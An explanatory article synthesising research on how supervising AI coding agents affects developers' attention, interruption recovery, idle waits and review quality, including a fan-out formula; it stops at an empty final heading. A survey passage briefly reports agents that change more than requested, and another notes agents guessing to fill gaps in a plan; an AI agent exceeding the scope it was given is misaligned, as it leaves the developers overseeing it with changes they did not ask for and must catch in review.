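# How supervising AI coding agents affects developers' attention and the quality of their review

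## From writing code to supervising agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, such as reading files, editing code, running tests and revising the code based on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) distinguishes agents from chat assistants and the autocomplete feature of a code editor. Unlike those tools, an agent can change a body of code across several steps on its own, so a developer can hand it a task and turn to something else. Programming then consists less of writing code and more of instructing the agent, waiting, and checking the code it writes.

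### One change, made three ways

An invoicing website might omit the last invoice when a customer exports her invoices to a spreadsheet. A developer who fixes this by hand first reproduces the fault, then reads through the code until she finds a loop that stops one row early. She corrects the loop, writes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and runs the other tests to check that nothing else broke. She does this in her own copy of the code. To get the fix into the team's shared code, she opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that colleagues can compare line by line with the old version. A colleague reviews it by reading the change, perhaps commenting or asking for corrections, and then approving or rejecting it. After approval, someone merges the pull request, which makes the changes part of the shared code, and from there they reach customers.

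A human review with at least one written comment counts as a substantive review. A human approval with no written comment is a silent approval, which may follow careful reading or none at all. In automated review, a program, usually an AI model, posts the comments or gives the approval. (Automated tests, by contrast, run the code and report whether it behaved as the tests require.) Uber says it uses agents to review code as well as to fix bugs, according to Libnanews' *Developers*, an article on how AI is changing the profession.

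When the developer writes the fix by hand, her attention stays on the code nearly the whole time. By the time she opens the pull request, she knows why the row went missing, which other explanations she ruled out, and what other code in the program interacts with that loop. The reviewer knows none of this and has to work it out from the changed lines. Still, one person has written the change and another has read it.

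Code completion changes this only a little. As she types, the editor suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines, and she accepts, edits or types over the suggestion. She still finds the faulty loop herself and decides how to fix it. Her attention now alternates between writing code and judging suggestions, but each suggestion is short and belongs to a problem she already has in mind. Park, Arvi and colleagues note in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) that early research on AI assistance looked at how programmers evaluate, accept and modify single suggestions.

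A developer working with an agent starts by opening a session, which is one continuous exchange with one agent about one task. She tells the agent that exported spreadsheets lack the last invoice and asks it to find the cause, fix it and add a test. The agent searches the code, edits it, runs the tests and may also open the pull request. An agent that works while she does something else is called a background agent. She could watch it work, but it produces text faster than she can read. According to figures from earlier work collected in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), agents produce roughly 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), while an adult reads English non-fiction at about 5 tokens a second. Code probably takes longer to read than non-fiction, so the real gap may be wider.

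When the agent finishes, the developer comes back to a change she did not write. The agent may have corrected the loop, or it may have left the loop alone and added a line that copies in the final invoice afterwards. The second version crashes when a customer with no invoices presses the button, but both versions pass the test she asked for. To tell them apart, she needs to understand why the row was missing, which is the part of the work she delegated. A colleague may still review the pull request after her, but neither of them will have written the code.

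Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram how they supervised the agents. The researchers started from Sheridan's older account of supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs, monitors and corrects an automated system such as an autopilot or an industrial robot. It has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The study of coding agents arrived at seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning guidance that the developer keeps repeating into material the agent can reuse). Writing code by hand appears in this scheme only as repair. Waiting, which Sheridan did not list, is a separate stage. Sheridan placed teaching before the machine starts work, but these developers generally taught the agent after review, by correcting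 it. The participants saw Sheridan's scheme before drawing their own, which probably made their drawings more like it, so the differences are more believable than the similarities.

The waiting stage matters because developers fill it with other work. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research who practise parallel AI coding, which means running several independent agent sessions at the same time. The consistent trigger for starting another session was idle time while a single agent worked. In one example they give, a developer has three sessions open, one building a user interface feature, one repairing a server fault and one writing tests. The second stops with a question, and the developer answers it while the other two continue. The first finishes, and the developer reviews the result and asks for an addition. Working this way adds two jobs that a single session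 hardly requires: dividing the work so that sessions don't edit the same files or wait for one another's results, and keeping track of which session has finished, stalled or stopped for an answer.

### Concentration and checking

In psychology, cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory and attention at a given time. Working memory holds only a few things at once, so a developer tracing a fault through four files may have no room for a fifth. When the load gets too high, she forgets a detail and has to look it up again.

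A context switch is a move from one task to another that requires keeping different information in mind. A developer who leaves a faulty loop to answer a colleague's question about the login page is switching context, while one who moves from the loop to its test hardly is, because both tasks need the same information. Developers lose time to context switches even when the switches are short.

Flow is sustained, absorbed concentration on a task whose difficulty matches the person's skill. In *New trend*, an issue of the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, Gergely describes programmers in flow as understanding the moving parts, building a solution, testing and improving it, and submitting the pull request when satisfied. An interruption breaks flow, and getting back into it takes time. He adds that not all engineers worked this way. When he managed engineers, the most productive people on his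 team switched tasks often, reviewing code for several projects and answering messages. He wonders whether senior engineers with those habits will take naturally to running agents in parallel.

Supervising agents could help or hurt a developer's concentration. Delegation could lower the mental load, since the agent does the searching and typing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, found that half of respondents (50.2%) hoped agents would make development feel less mentally demanding. But delegation could also replace one absorbing task with a series of short ones, each with its own facts to recall.

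A developer who supervises agents reviews code that she did not write, perhaps while other sessions wait for her. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, told Gergely that he had cut back on parallel agents because "it's only so much my mind can review!" In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48.0% of those who answered a question on trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and just 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Verifying code takes concentration, so the quality of review depends partly on the developer's attention. Observation would be needed to show whether developers with several sessions open act as their survey answers suggest.

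### How many developers work this way

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the largest independent survey with 2026 figures. It collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries between 23 June and 5 August. Of the 17,464 people who answered the question about which AI tools they use, 65.9% ticked coding assistants or agents, according to Libnanews, and 17.2% said they use no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants and agents use them daily. Multiplying the two shares suggests that about 48% of those who answered use these tools daily. The share of the sample using agents daily could be lower but not higher, because the survey put assistants and agents in one category, which would also include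 someone who only accepts completed lines.

Respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own site, blog or mailing list, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers worldwide. Only slightly more than half of them answered the question on tools. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the use of AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, and the 2026 figures imply roughly 83%. But through 2025 Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools in their development process, and in 2026 it asked them to tick the kinds of tools they used at work. The new wording may explain part of the 2026 increase.

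In late April 2026, a smaller Stack Overflow survey asked about 1,100 developers and other working professionals about agents alone. 59% said they used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 annual survey, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). JetBrains, which has an interest in the matter because it sells programming tools, found much higher use. In its survey of over 15,000 professional developers between May and July, 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily, according to a Japanese report, ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地*. In the April survey, 50% used them at least weekly.

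Differences in respondents' roles explain little of that gap. The April sample included students and executives, but the figure for full-stack developers (those who work on both the visible part of a site and the servers behind it) was 51%, almost the same as for everyone else. One to three months of growth may explain some of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from sampling and from how people interpret the word "agent". JetBrains calls its survey "globally representative" in *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a stronger claim than Stack Overflow makes for its own. Based on the three surveys, between two fifths and two thirds of developers were probably using agents every day by the middle of 2026.

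Libnanews reports that Uber attributes more than 70% of its pull requests to agents. But a pull request may change one line or a thousand, so this figure doesn't measure the share of code agents write or the share of work they do.

The figures on parallel use are much weaker. In the April survey, 69% of respondents described their workflow as a single agent, 17% used multiple specialized agents and 16% used multiple overlapping or coordinated ones. These shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so up to about a third of respondents used more than one agent. But the question was whether people "coordinate/monitor multi-agent activities", which describes a single system whose agents pass work to each other at least as well as it describes three sessions in separate windows. A developer running three ordinary sessions side by side could therefore have ticked "single agent". The survey may overstate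 or understate parallel use, and the published results don't show which.

Figures from three other sources don't show how many developers run agents in parallel. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 91.1% of respondents had used at least two agent products, such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, but someone who used both in the same year may not have used them at the same time. The sample also included only people who used agents. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today*, a software vendor's survey, gives a median of 5 agents and a mean of 10.7, but it asked how many agents the respondent's *team* was running, and a few very large answers (one was 256) raised the mean. Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues estimated that 45.3% of their coding took place in parallel sessions. The researchers had recruited them through an internal mailing list for their extensive experience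 of running more than two sessions at a time, and half were doctoral interns, so their answers describe how practised users work.

At a cautious guess, a minority of agent users, perhaps a third at most, regularly ran several agents in spring 2026. The share could easily be higher now, given how fast single-agent use grew over the preceding year. The April survey suggests that people who run several agents rely on them more heavily than people who run one. Among respondents with a single-agent setup, 54% used it daily, compared with 85% of those with several specialized agents and 77% of those with coordinated ones.

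## What interruptions cost programmers

A developer with several agents switches tasks many times a day. Most claims about how this affects her concentration rest on research older than coding agents. For example, in *Omo*, Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026) present a tool that gives each piece of agent work its own room in a virtual world. To show that returning to such work is hard, they cite an analysis of recorded programming, a 2002 model of memory and a 2008 experiment with office email. Each of these measured something narrower than loss of focus, and the details affect how far the results apply to work with agents.

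### Getting back into the code

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed code-editor logs from 85 programmers doing their normal work in 2005. Twelve worked at one company and used Microsoft's Visual Studio, and the other 73 were volunteers who used the Eclipse editor. The logs recorded each edit and many of the programmers' moves around the code. Parnin and Rugaber counted any gap of 15 minutes or more as a break, which gave them about 10,000 stretches of work. They then timed how long programmers took to make their first edit after each break.

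Programmers made their first edit within a minute of returning to work in only 10% of the sessions that included any editing. In about 30%, they took more than half an hour. Parnin and Rugaber call these figures an upper bound on the time needed to resume a task, though people often quote them as recovery times. A programmer back from lunch may be starting a new task, and anyone reads code for a while before changing it. The logs also don't record why a programmer stopped. A colleague may have interrupted her, or she may have spent 20 minutes in a web browser looking for an example. Parnin and Rugaber suspect that the sessions with delays of more than half an hour involved debugging.

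The logs are more useful for showing how programmers resumed work. In the Visual Studio group, the programmer made her first edit without looking at any other part of the code in only 7.5% of stretches. In 17%, including those cases, she returned to the method (a named block of code that does one job) she had last edited. When she did, she made her first edit within a minute 35% of the time, compared with 16% when she looked elsewhere first. On average she visited seven places before changing anything, so a good part of the delay was rereading. DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* and found that they also relied heavily on notes to themselves, which an editor can't log.

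### Why the thread gets lost

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, offer an explanation of what happens to a task that someone sets aside. A goal, in their sense, is an intention such as "check whether this loop stops one row early". Each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal at a given moment directs what the person does. Activation rises when she brings the goal to mind and falls as time passes:

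$$m = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the activation, $n$ is the number of times she has brought the goal to mind, and $T$ is the time since she formed it.

Suppose a developer concentrates on the loop for one second and brings the goal to mind ten times, which is about the maximum rate in the model. The goal's activation is then ln(10), or 2.3. She turns to another task for three minutes and doesn't think about the loop. $T$ is now 181 seconds, and the goal's activation has dropped to about −0.3. A goal from the other task, which she has just fixed in mind in the same way, has an activation of 2.3. If she now asks herself what she was doing, she will usually recall the newer goal.

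To recall her goal after an interruption, a programmer needs a cue, which is something she sees or thinks of that is linked to the goal and makes it easier to recall. The link forms only if she had the cue and the goal in mind together before she switched tasks. If a loop was on her screen when she decided to check it, seeing the loop again will probably remind her. A sticky note works for the same reason, provided she wrote it before switching.

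Altmann and Trafton first tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs and must remember several pending moves. In later experiments, reported in *Task Interruption*, they measured the resumption lag, the time between returning to an interrupted task and doing the next useful step in it. The 96 students in these experiments planned missions for simulated tanks. Ten times in every 20 minutes, the computer switched them to classifying objects on a radar screen for 30 to 45 seconds. After each interruption they took 3.8 seconds to act, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions.

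The experiments also tested the role of cues. An alert warned the students between two and eight seconds before each interruption, and for half of them the screen went blank during the warning. With eight seconds' warning, students who could still see their task resumed it faster than those who couldn't, as the model predicts. With two or four seconds, the groups didn't differ. The effect across all four experiments fell just short of the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.06), so the evidence for cues is decent but not conclusive.

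A two-second delay is far shorter than the minutes recorded in the programmers' logs. Part of the difference must come from programmers who were starting something new. The rest is plausible, because a programmer has much more to reconstruct than a student with a few tanks and has to find most of it by reading.

Some interruptions also do more damage than others of the same length. To subtract 38 from 92 in her head, a person has to remember that she borrowed a ten. Psychologists use the term "problem state" for an intermediate result like this, which the next step requires but which isn't visible anywhere. Borst's doctoral dissertation, *The Problem State Bottleneck* (2012), argues that people can hold only one problem state at a time. When two tasks each require one, a person has to store one result in memory and retrieve the other at every switch. Retrieving it takes time, and sometimes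 she recalls an outdated value.

In the main experiments, participants alternated between subtracting large numbers and typing text. Each task had an easy version and a hard version, and only the hard version required them to remember information between responses. When both tasks were hard, participants were slower and made more errors than expected from the difficulty of each task alone. When only one was hard, they had just one problem state to keep and could leave it in place while doing the other task.

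For a developer, this means that the content of an interruption matters as well as its length. Suppose she is tracing a fault through four files when an agent in another session asks for permission to run the tests. She can say yes and still have the trace in mind. If the agent asks which of two database designs she prefers, she has to think about the designs and loses her place in the trace. Writing down what she has found so far should help her keep it, because the account predicts that the extra disruption shrinks when the intermediate result is in view.

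### Faster and more stressed

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* that people completed interrupted work faster than uninterrupted work, although having to return to a task repeatedly might be expected to slow them down. They asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager back from holiday and answer three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged roughly every two minutes with a question that participants had to answer at once. The questions were about staff in one batch and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party.

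Mark and colleagues found that participants finished a batch in 22.8 minutes without interruptions and in 20.3 or 20.6 minutes with them, not counting the time spent on the supervisor. The topic of the questions didn't significantly affect that time, and participants made about as many errors in all three batches. But they rated their stress at over 9 on a 20-point scale when the supervisor kept calling and at 6.9 when he didn't, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. The researchers think people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose.

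This result probably depends on the task. Each email was short and unrelated to the others, so participants had little to forget. They could also save time by writing less, and their replies were slightly shorter when they were interrupted. The study measured quality by typing errors and politeness, which wouldn't catch a careless answer. In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress*, Conard and Marsh gave 110 students a jigsaw puzzle, which can't be finished faster by doing less of it. Uninterrupted students were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. Code review seems closer to the emails. A reviewer who feels rushed can read less closely and still approve the change, so measuring her speed wouldn't reveal the effect of the interruption.

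Mark's 2008 paper does not measure how long people take to refocus after an interruption, although many articles cite it for the claim that this takes about 23 minutes. The only similar figure in the paper is 22.8 minutes for a batch of emails handled without interruptions. The claim more likely comes from Mark's earlier observations of office workers, which she discussed in an interview with Gallup. Observers in such a study can time how long a person is away from a task, including any time spent on other work. If the figure does come from there, it measures time away from the task rather than the time needed to concentrate after returning.

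The 15-minute figure that programmers cite for interruptions also has little evidence behind it. *Programmer Interrupted*, a blog post on this research, describes it as a number people pass around and says that interviews with programmers in 1998 produced a similar one. The figure is therefore largely an estimate from memory.

### The task that comes next

Resumption lag delays the task a person returns to. The task they move on to can also suffer, because some of their thoughts stay on the previous one. *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009) called this attention residue. *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how Leroy measured it. She gave 84 students a word puzzle, which she had made impossible for some of them to finish. She put half of the students under time pressure by telling them that other people had struggled to succeed in the five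 minutes available. The students then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Leroy measured residue by how fast they recognised words from the puzzle, since students who were still thinking about it should recognise those words unusually fast.

Students who finished the puzzle under time pressure showed less attention residue than the rest, including those who finished it without pressure. In a second experiment, 78 students went from the puzzle to appraising job applicants' CVs, and again those who had finished under pressure did better. Leroy thinks a tight deadline makes people feel more certain that a task is over.

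Leroy and Glomb later tested a remedy in two experiments, with 66 and 44 students, reported in the University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018). Before leaving an unfinished task, some students took a minute to note where they had stopped and what remained to do. They remembered more from the CVs they read next, and made better decisions about them, than students who wrote no note. The researchers did not test whether the note also helped when people went back to the first task.

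Appraising CVs is the task in these experiments most like reviewing code, because both involve reading something dense and reaching a judgement on it. Leroy's work is therefore the best reason in the older research to expect that a developer who has just left one session will review the next one less well, although this is an inference from students reading CVs.

### How far this applies to agents

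When the developer with the missing invoice gives that task to an agent, she chooses when to switch, and she does so at a natural breakpoint, just after writing the instruction. Both should make switching easier. At a breakpoint, she has few intermediate results to lose. Parnin and Rugaber cite an experiment in which people's pupils, which widen under mental load, returned to normal as soon as they completed a subtask. People also seem to look for such moments when they can. Salvucci and Bogunovich (2010) found that people who had to move between an email task and a chat switched when they had nothing to hold in mind. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one of the 12 daily agent users interviewed said that moving to another task was easier when their mind went there naturally than when someone else prompted them.

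But switching tasks at a breakpoint doesn't guarantee that people stop thinking about the first task. Some of Leroy's students finished their puzzle without time pressure and still kept thinking about it. The developer hasn't even finished, since the invoice is still missing and the agent may get it wrong. And as Pu and colleagues point out, a user who turns to something else still has to monitor the agent.

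The agent then determines when the developer is needed again. If she answers its question at once, she interrupts whatever she took up in the meantime, and that second task suffers. Altmann and Trafton's experiments and those of Mark and colleagues cover this case best, because a computer or a supervisor chose when to interrupt the participants. The disruption should be greatest when the second task is a review, with several half-checked suspicions in her head, and the agent's question also takes some working out. However, Mark's participants had to respond immediately in the laboratory, while a developer can usually read to the end of a file and jot down a note first, although this leaves the agent idle.

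Parnin and Rugaber's logs cover real programming, but they don't show which switches programmers chose and which were forced on them. Because of the 15-minute threshold, a programmer who left her editor for five minutes would count as never having left. The best-known figures on programmers therefore leave out breaks as short as many agent runs.

All of the laboratory tasks also stayed the same while the person was away, whereas an agent changes the code. A loop the developer meant to check may be gone when she returns, along with the cue it gave her for resuming her work. Even small changes can matter. Parnin and Rugaber cite an experiment in which moving the mouse cursor away from the last button a person had clicked lengthened the resumption lag.

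The time to a first edit is also a poor measure for developers supervising an agent, because they may not edit anything. Hapuarachchi and Edwards have designed, but not yet run, a study that would count a return to the task as correct only if the person can state the original goal, explain what the agent changed and give a sensible next instruction.

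## What developers do while an agent works

Once a developer has handed a task to an agent, she can rest, watch it work, do something related to the task, or start another agent. In 2026, Pu and colleagues studied this waiting period, and Park and colleagues studied the whole job of supervising an agent, of which waiting is one stage.

### Supervisory control

Supervisory control is older than coding agents, and much of the early work on it concerned remote-controlled machines. An operator on Earth steering a mechanical arm in space sees each movement only after a delay, so he has to move the arm a little, then stop and wait. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recounts that researchers in the 1960s got around the delay by giving the machine more of the job. The operator sends it a goal and some constraints, and the machine carries out the task using its own sensors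 and reports back, much as a subordinate would to a manager. One operator can supervise many such machines.

Suppose a robotic arm has to replace a panel on a satellite. In Sheridan's scheme, the operator first plans the job by working out what the arm can do and what it must not touch. He then teaches the arm by turning the plan into commands its computer can execute. He monitors the arm while it moves. If it slips, he intervenes, either by revising the commands, which returns him to teaching, or by taking more direct control. Afterwards he learns from what happened and plans the next job differently.

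### One task, several waits

A single task, such as repairing the export that omits a customer's last invoice, can illustrate the seven stages that Park and colleagues propose for coding agents. In the first stage, Plan, the developer writes that every invoice must appear in the spreadsheet, that the agent must not change how the site stores invoices, and that a test must confirm the result. The agent can use this plan directly as its first instruction, so she doesn't need Sheridan's separate teaching step. She may revise the plan several times, using the agent's criticisms, before she lets the agent start.

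While the agent runs, a developer moves between the Monitor and Wait stages. She might read the agent's reasoning for a minute, see that it has opened the right file, and turn to her email. The developers in the study distinguished the two stages because they stopped following the agent during Wait. One used the time to plan and hand over another piece of work, and another sometimes watched YouTube. If the developer checks again and finds that the agent has misunderstood the problem, she stops it and returns to the Plan stage.

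Review starts when the agent finishes. Sheridan counted this checking as part of monitoring, but the developers described it as a separate task and rarely finished it in one pass. One of them first looked at which tests passed, then tried the feature by hand. In the invoice example, the tests pass, but the export crashes for a customer with no invoices. The developer can Teach the agent by telling it about the crash, then wait and review again. Or she can make a Manual Fix by correcting the loop herself and go straight back to Review. A developer repairing a trading system made one correction by hand because it was faster than asking the agent.

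When she is satisfied, she may Update Assets. For example, she could add the line "Test every export with an empty list" to a file of standing instructions for the agent. That line then becomes part of her next plan.

One delegated task can involve several waits, because a developer waits again each time she sends the work back to the agent. After each wait, she has to pick up the task again and may need time to get back into it.

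Park and colleagues drew up the scheme from their first eight sessions and checked it against the other 11. They dropped one stage and added one loop. No new stages appeared in the later sessions, so the list is probably fairly complete for work of this kind. But the tasks had to fit into about 40 minutes, and the developers shared their screens and talked aloud throughout. They may well have read the agent's reasoning more closely than usual because a researcher was watching. The study also doesn't show how long developers spend in each stage.

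### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Pu and colleagues use the term "micro-wait" for a wait of roughly 15 seconds to several minutes whose length the user can't predict. A chatbot usually replies within seconds, which leaves no time to do anything else. A tool that spends a long time on a research question lets the user leave and notifies her when it finishes. During a micro-wait, she doesn't know whether she has time for another task or whether the agent will stop and need an answer.

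In Pu and colleagues' laboratory test, the median wait for the agent was just over a minute. A few developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reported longer runs of 15 to 25 minutes, for prototypes or among advanced users.

Before that test, they interviewed 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company. Four were software engineers, four designers and four researchers, and their tools included image and video generators as well as coding agents. Each person was asked to go through their last two or three waits for an agent, which should give more accurate answers than asking what they usually do, though it still relies on memory.

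Ten of the 12 often watched the agent. A user who sees an error can stop the agent before it builds on the mistake, and one of the ten had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder. The respondents to *From Delegation to Action Approval* still had to step in when agents misunderstood a task or changed more than requested. But reading the agent's running account of its work took up people's attention, and they struggled to pick out the important decisions or errors. A person without a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all and said "I basically trust it." Watching also didn't guarantee that people noticed the end of a run, and one interviewee reported missing it "all the time".

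Seven of the 12 interviewees picked up their phones or opened social media, which takes little effort. None described it as helping them sustain attention, although Pu and colleagues cite research suggesting that short breaks can do so. One called it a poor use of time, and another said they spent longer on Twitter than they intended. People probably don't get much rest from a one-minute wait that could end at any moment.

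Doing something related to the task while waiting keeps the relevant facts in mind, which should make returning to it easier. Some interviewees planned their next step while they waited, but they had to open another tab to write it down, and a new chat there had no access to the run in progress. Two people in the later test avoided this problem by choosing tasks that needed little background, such as thinking of a name for the restaurant in their video.

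Eleven of the 12 had switched to another work task. That task may be a second agent session, and Long and colleagues found that idle time usually prompts developers to start one. A participant in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) used to do one thing at a time and now does two or three while waiting for AI to respond. Working this way lets developers get more work done in the same time.

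Leaving an agent running divides a developer's attention, in addition to the time she loses in switching back. In most experiments on interruptions, a person puts one task aside, does another and returns. A developer has to keep part of her attention on the agent, because it may finish, stall or ask a question while she is busy elsewhere. Six of the 16 people in the test described breaking off a side task to check on the agent, and one of them said that "your vigilance is everywhere". Pu and colleagues also cite evidence that switching tasks hurts performance even when people choose to do it, so letting developers decide when to switch doesn't remove the problem.

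### Making the wait useful

Pu and colleagues designed Sidecar to give users more reason to stay while an agent works. It is a second chat next to the agent's own that can read the conversation and the unfinished work but can't change either. Below the chat, it lists decisions the agent has made on points the user left open, and ideas for what to do next. The user can ask about a decision or draft the next instruction before the agent finishes. The interviewees had disliked the idea of anything that demanded a response, so the lists are in small text that is easy to ignore.

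The 16 people who tested Sidecar also worked at a large technology company. Half built small web tools and half made videos, and each did one task of about 15 minutes with Sidecar and one without. Without it, they left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time in other tabs, compared with 7 of 63 waits and 13% of the time with it. The 35% doesn't include time on phones or in programs outside the browser, so their attention was probably elsewhere for longer. However, people switched away more during the video tasks, where the screen showed little more than a spinner, so the 35% would probably have been lower for programming alone.

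Participants also reported that their attention drifted less with Sidecar, with a median rating of 3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6 without it. But their rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5. They welcomed some of the extra thinking, but also spent effort working out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. One participant was still following up a suggestion when the next one seemed about to appear.

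It is less clear that Sidecar helped people check the agent's work. Participants' ratings of how well they understood what the AI was doing rose only from 4.5 to 5, which could easily be chance. Six said they had caught unwanted decisions during a run, but many paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code, and Pu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the finished work. Five said novelty was part of Sidecar's appeal, so that appeal may fade with use. Participants also weren't working on their own tasks, and people with a real deadline might fill their waits quite differently.

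The researchers suggest letting users set rules for the tool, such as no suggestions during debugging. For people with several agents, they propose a version that points to the run most in need of attention. Participants repeatedly asked for a simpler feature, an indication of how long the wait would last, which could help a user decide whether to stay. Pu and colleagues tried having a model predict the wait from the early part of a run, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use.

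### Planning more and sharing the review

Developers can also make waits less demanding by reducing the need to watch the agent. Park and colleagues studied how they do this by analysing 12,912 comments in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Many commenters put much of their effort into the plan. They list what the agent must not do and which files it may change, or they define in one line what counts as finished. Some have the agent interview them about the task until it runs out of questions. Others have one model write the plan and a second criticise it until the two agree.

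In the invoice example, the developer could specify at the start that a customer with no invoices should get an empty spreadsheet, and ask for a test of that. If the agent's code crashes in this case, the test fails during the run, and the agent can fix the code before she returns. She has less reason to watch because she has left fewer decisions to the agent. Her review is also easier because she can compare the change with a written requirement. She still has to think of this case before seeing any code, but she can do so in one stretch, while no agent is running.

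Commenters said that good plans let them leave agents alone, in one case for days, and that they needed fewer rounds of correction. This evidence is weak because the commenters were describing their own habits and were probably unusually keen on supervision, since Park and colleagues chose the threads with the most passages about it. The researchers say that whether more planning reduces later correction still needs testing. A plan can't replace review entirely. One of the 19 observed developers said that the agent fills gaps in a plan by guessing, and that the guesses become visible only during review.

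Commenters delegated review to other agents more often than any other part of supervision. Some use a model from a different company because they expect it to miss different problems. Others run separate checks for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because an agent that looks for everything at once tends to give generic advice. The reviewing agent can send problems back to the agent that wrote the code, and the two repeat this until the reviewer finds no more. Some developers also set up hooks, small programs that run automatically at fixed points. One commenter's hook runs the most relevant test after each edit, so the agent gets the result before it makes further changes.

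If a second agent reviews the first agent's code, most of the obvious mistakes should be gone by the time the developer looks at it, and she can concentrate on questions of judgement. But she has to decide in advance what the reviewing agent will look for and when the exchange between the agents should stop. If both agents work from the same incomplete plan, the reviewing agent may approve the first agent's mistakes.

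Commenters kept part of the work for themselves, both to catch errors and to keep understanding their own software. To maintain that understanding, some read the code after each run, and others still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand. One periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". An automated review might correctly report that the export now works, but the developer could read it and still not know why the row was missing. She may need to know that when she plans the next change to the same code.

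Some developers also keep records to help them return to a task. One commenter has the agent write the current state of the work and the next steps to a file. The students in Leroy and Glomb's experiments wrote similar notes themselves. If part of the benefit came from writing the note, an agent's summary may help a developer resume the old task but do little to help her stop thinking about it while she works on the next one.

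## How many agents one developer can supervise

A developer who starts another agent during every wait will soon have more finished work than she can look at, because each agent needs her attention between runs and she can attend to only one at a time. Robotics researchers ran into the same limit in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to run several search robots at once. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of automated systems one person can keep usefully busy. Their formula for it also works for coding agents, with some adjustments.

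### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that drives in whatever direction its operator sets and stops when it hits a tree. Its neglect time is how long it can run before it needs help. The interaction time is how long the operator then takes to see where the robot is, work out a way round the tree and set a new direction.

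For a coding agent, let $T$ be the minutes it runs alone and $I$ the minutes of attention it needs before it can run again. One full cycle takes $T + I$ minutes. If a developer has $N$ agents, each needs $I$ minutes of her time per cycle, so she spends $N \times I$ minutes on them altogether. That has to fit into the length of the cycle:

$$N \times I \le T + I \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \le 1 + \frac{T}{I}$$

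*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reaches the same result by counting how many interactions fit into one robot's neglect time. If three fit, the operator can look after three other robots while the first one runs, for a total of four.

The result is an upper limit. It assumes that the agents are all alike and don't affect one another, but two agents editing the same file do affect each other. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run unattended long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose a developer has one agent whose work takes 20 minutes to review and another that stops for instructions every 10 minutes. While she reviews the first agent's work, the second will sit idle for at least 10 minutes.

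A high fan-out isn't valuable in itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can neglect a slow robot for longer because it takes longer to reach the next tree. A developer with slower agents could likewise supervise more of them without finishing more work. A longer neglect time doesn't always help either. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic and then works alone for a long time, but the orders take so long to write that the operator gains nothing. A very detailed plan for a coding agent could have the same drawback, since the time the developer spends writing it is part of $I$.

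Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the formula with simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. They gave each participant 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measured the average number moving. Their first paid volunteers hadn't tried very hard, so the researchers had groups of eight race for prize money. Participants kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, 2.9 of those that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 of those that planned a route around them. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the last figure rose to 9.1.

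Olsen and Wood couldn't time the interactions directly because most of the work took place in the operator's head, so they divided the time a robot stayed active by the measured fan-out. The controls were identical for all three types of robot, so if the formula holds, the result should be the same for each. In the first races it roughly was. But when they slowed the bouncing robots down so that people could run more of them at once, the calculated attention per interaction rose from about 2.5 to 3.5. Olsen and Wood think operators with more robots spend longer deciding which one needs help and recalling what it was doing. If developers do too, $I$ grows with the number of agents, and the formula overstates how many one person can manage.

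### A worked example

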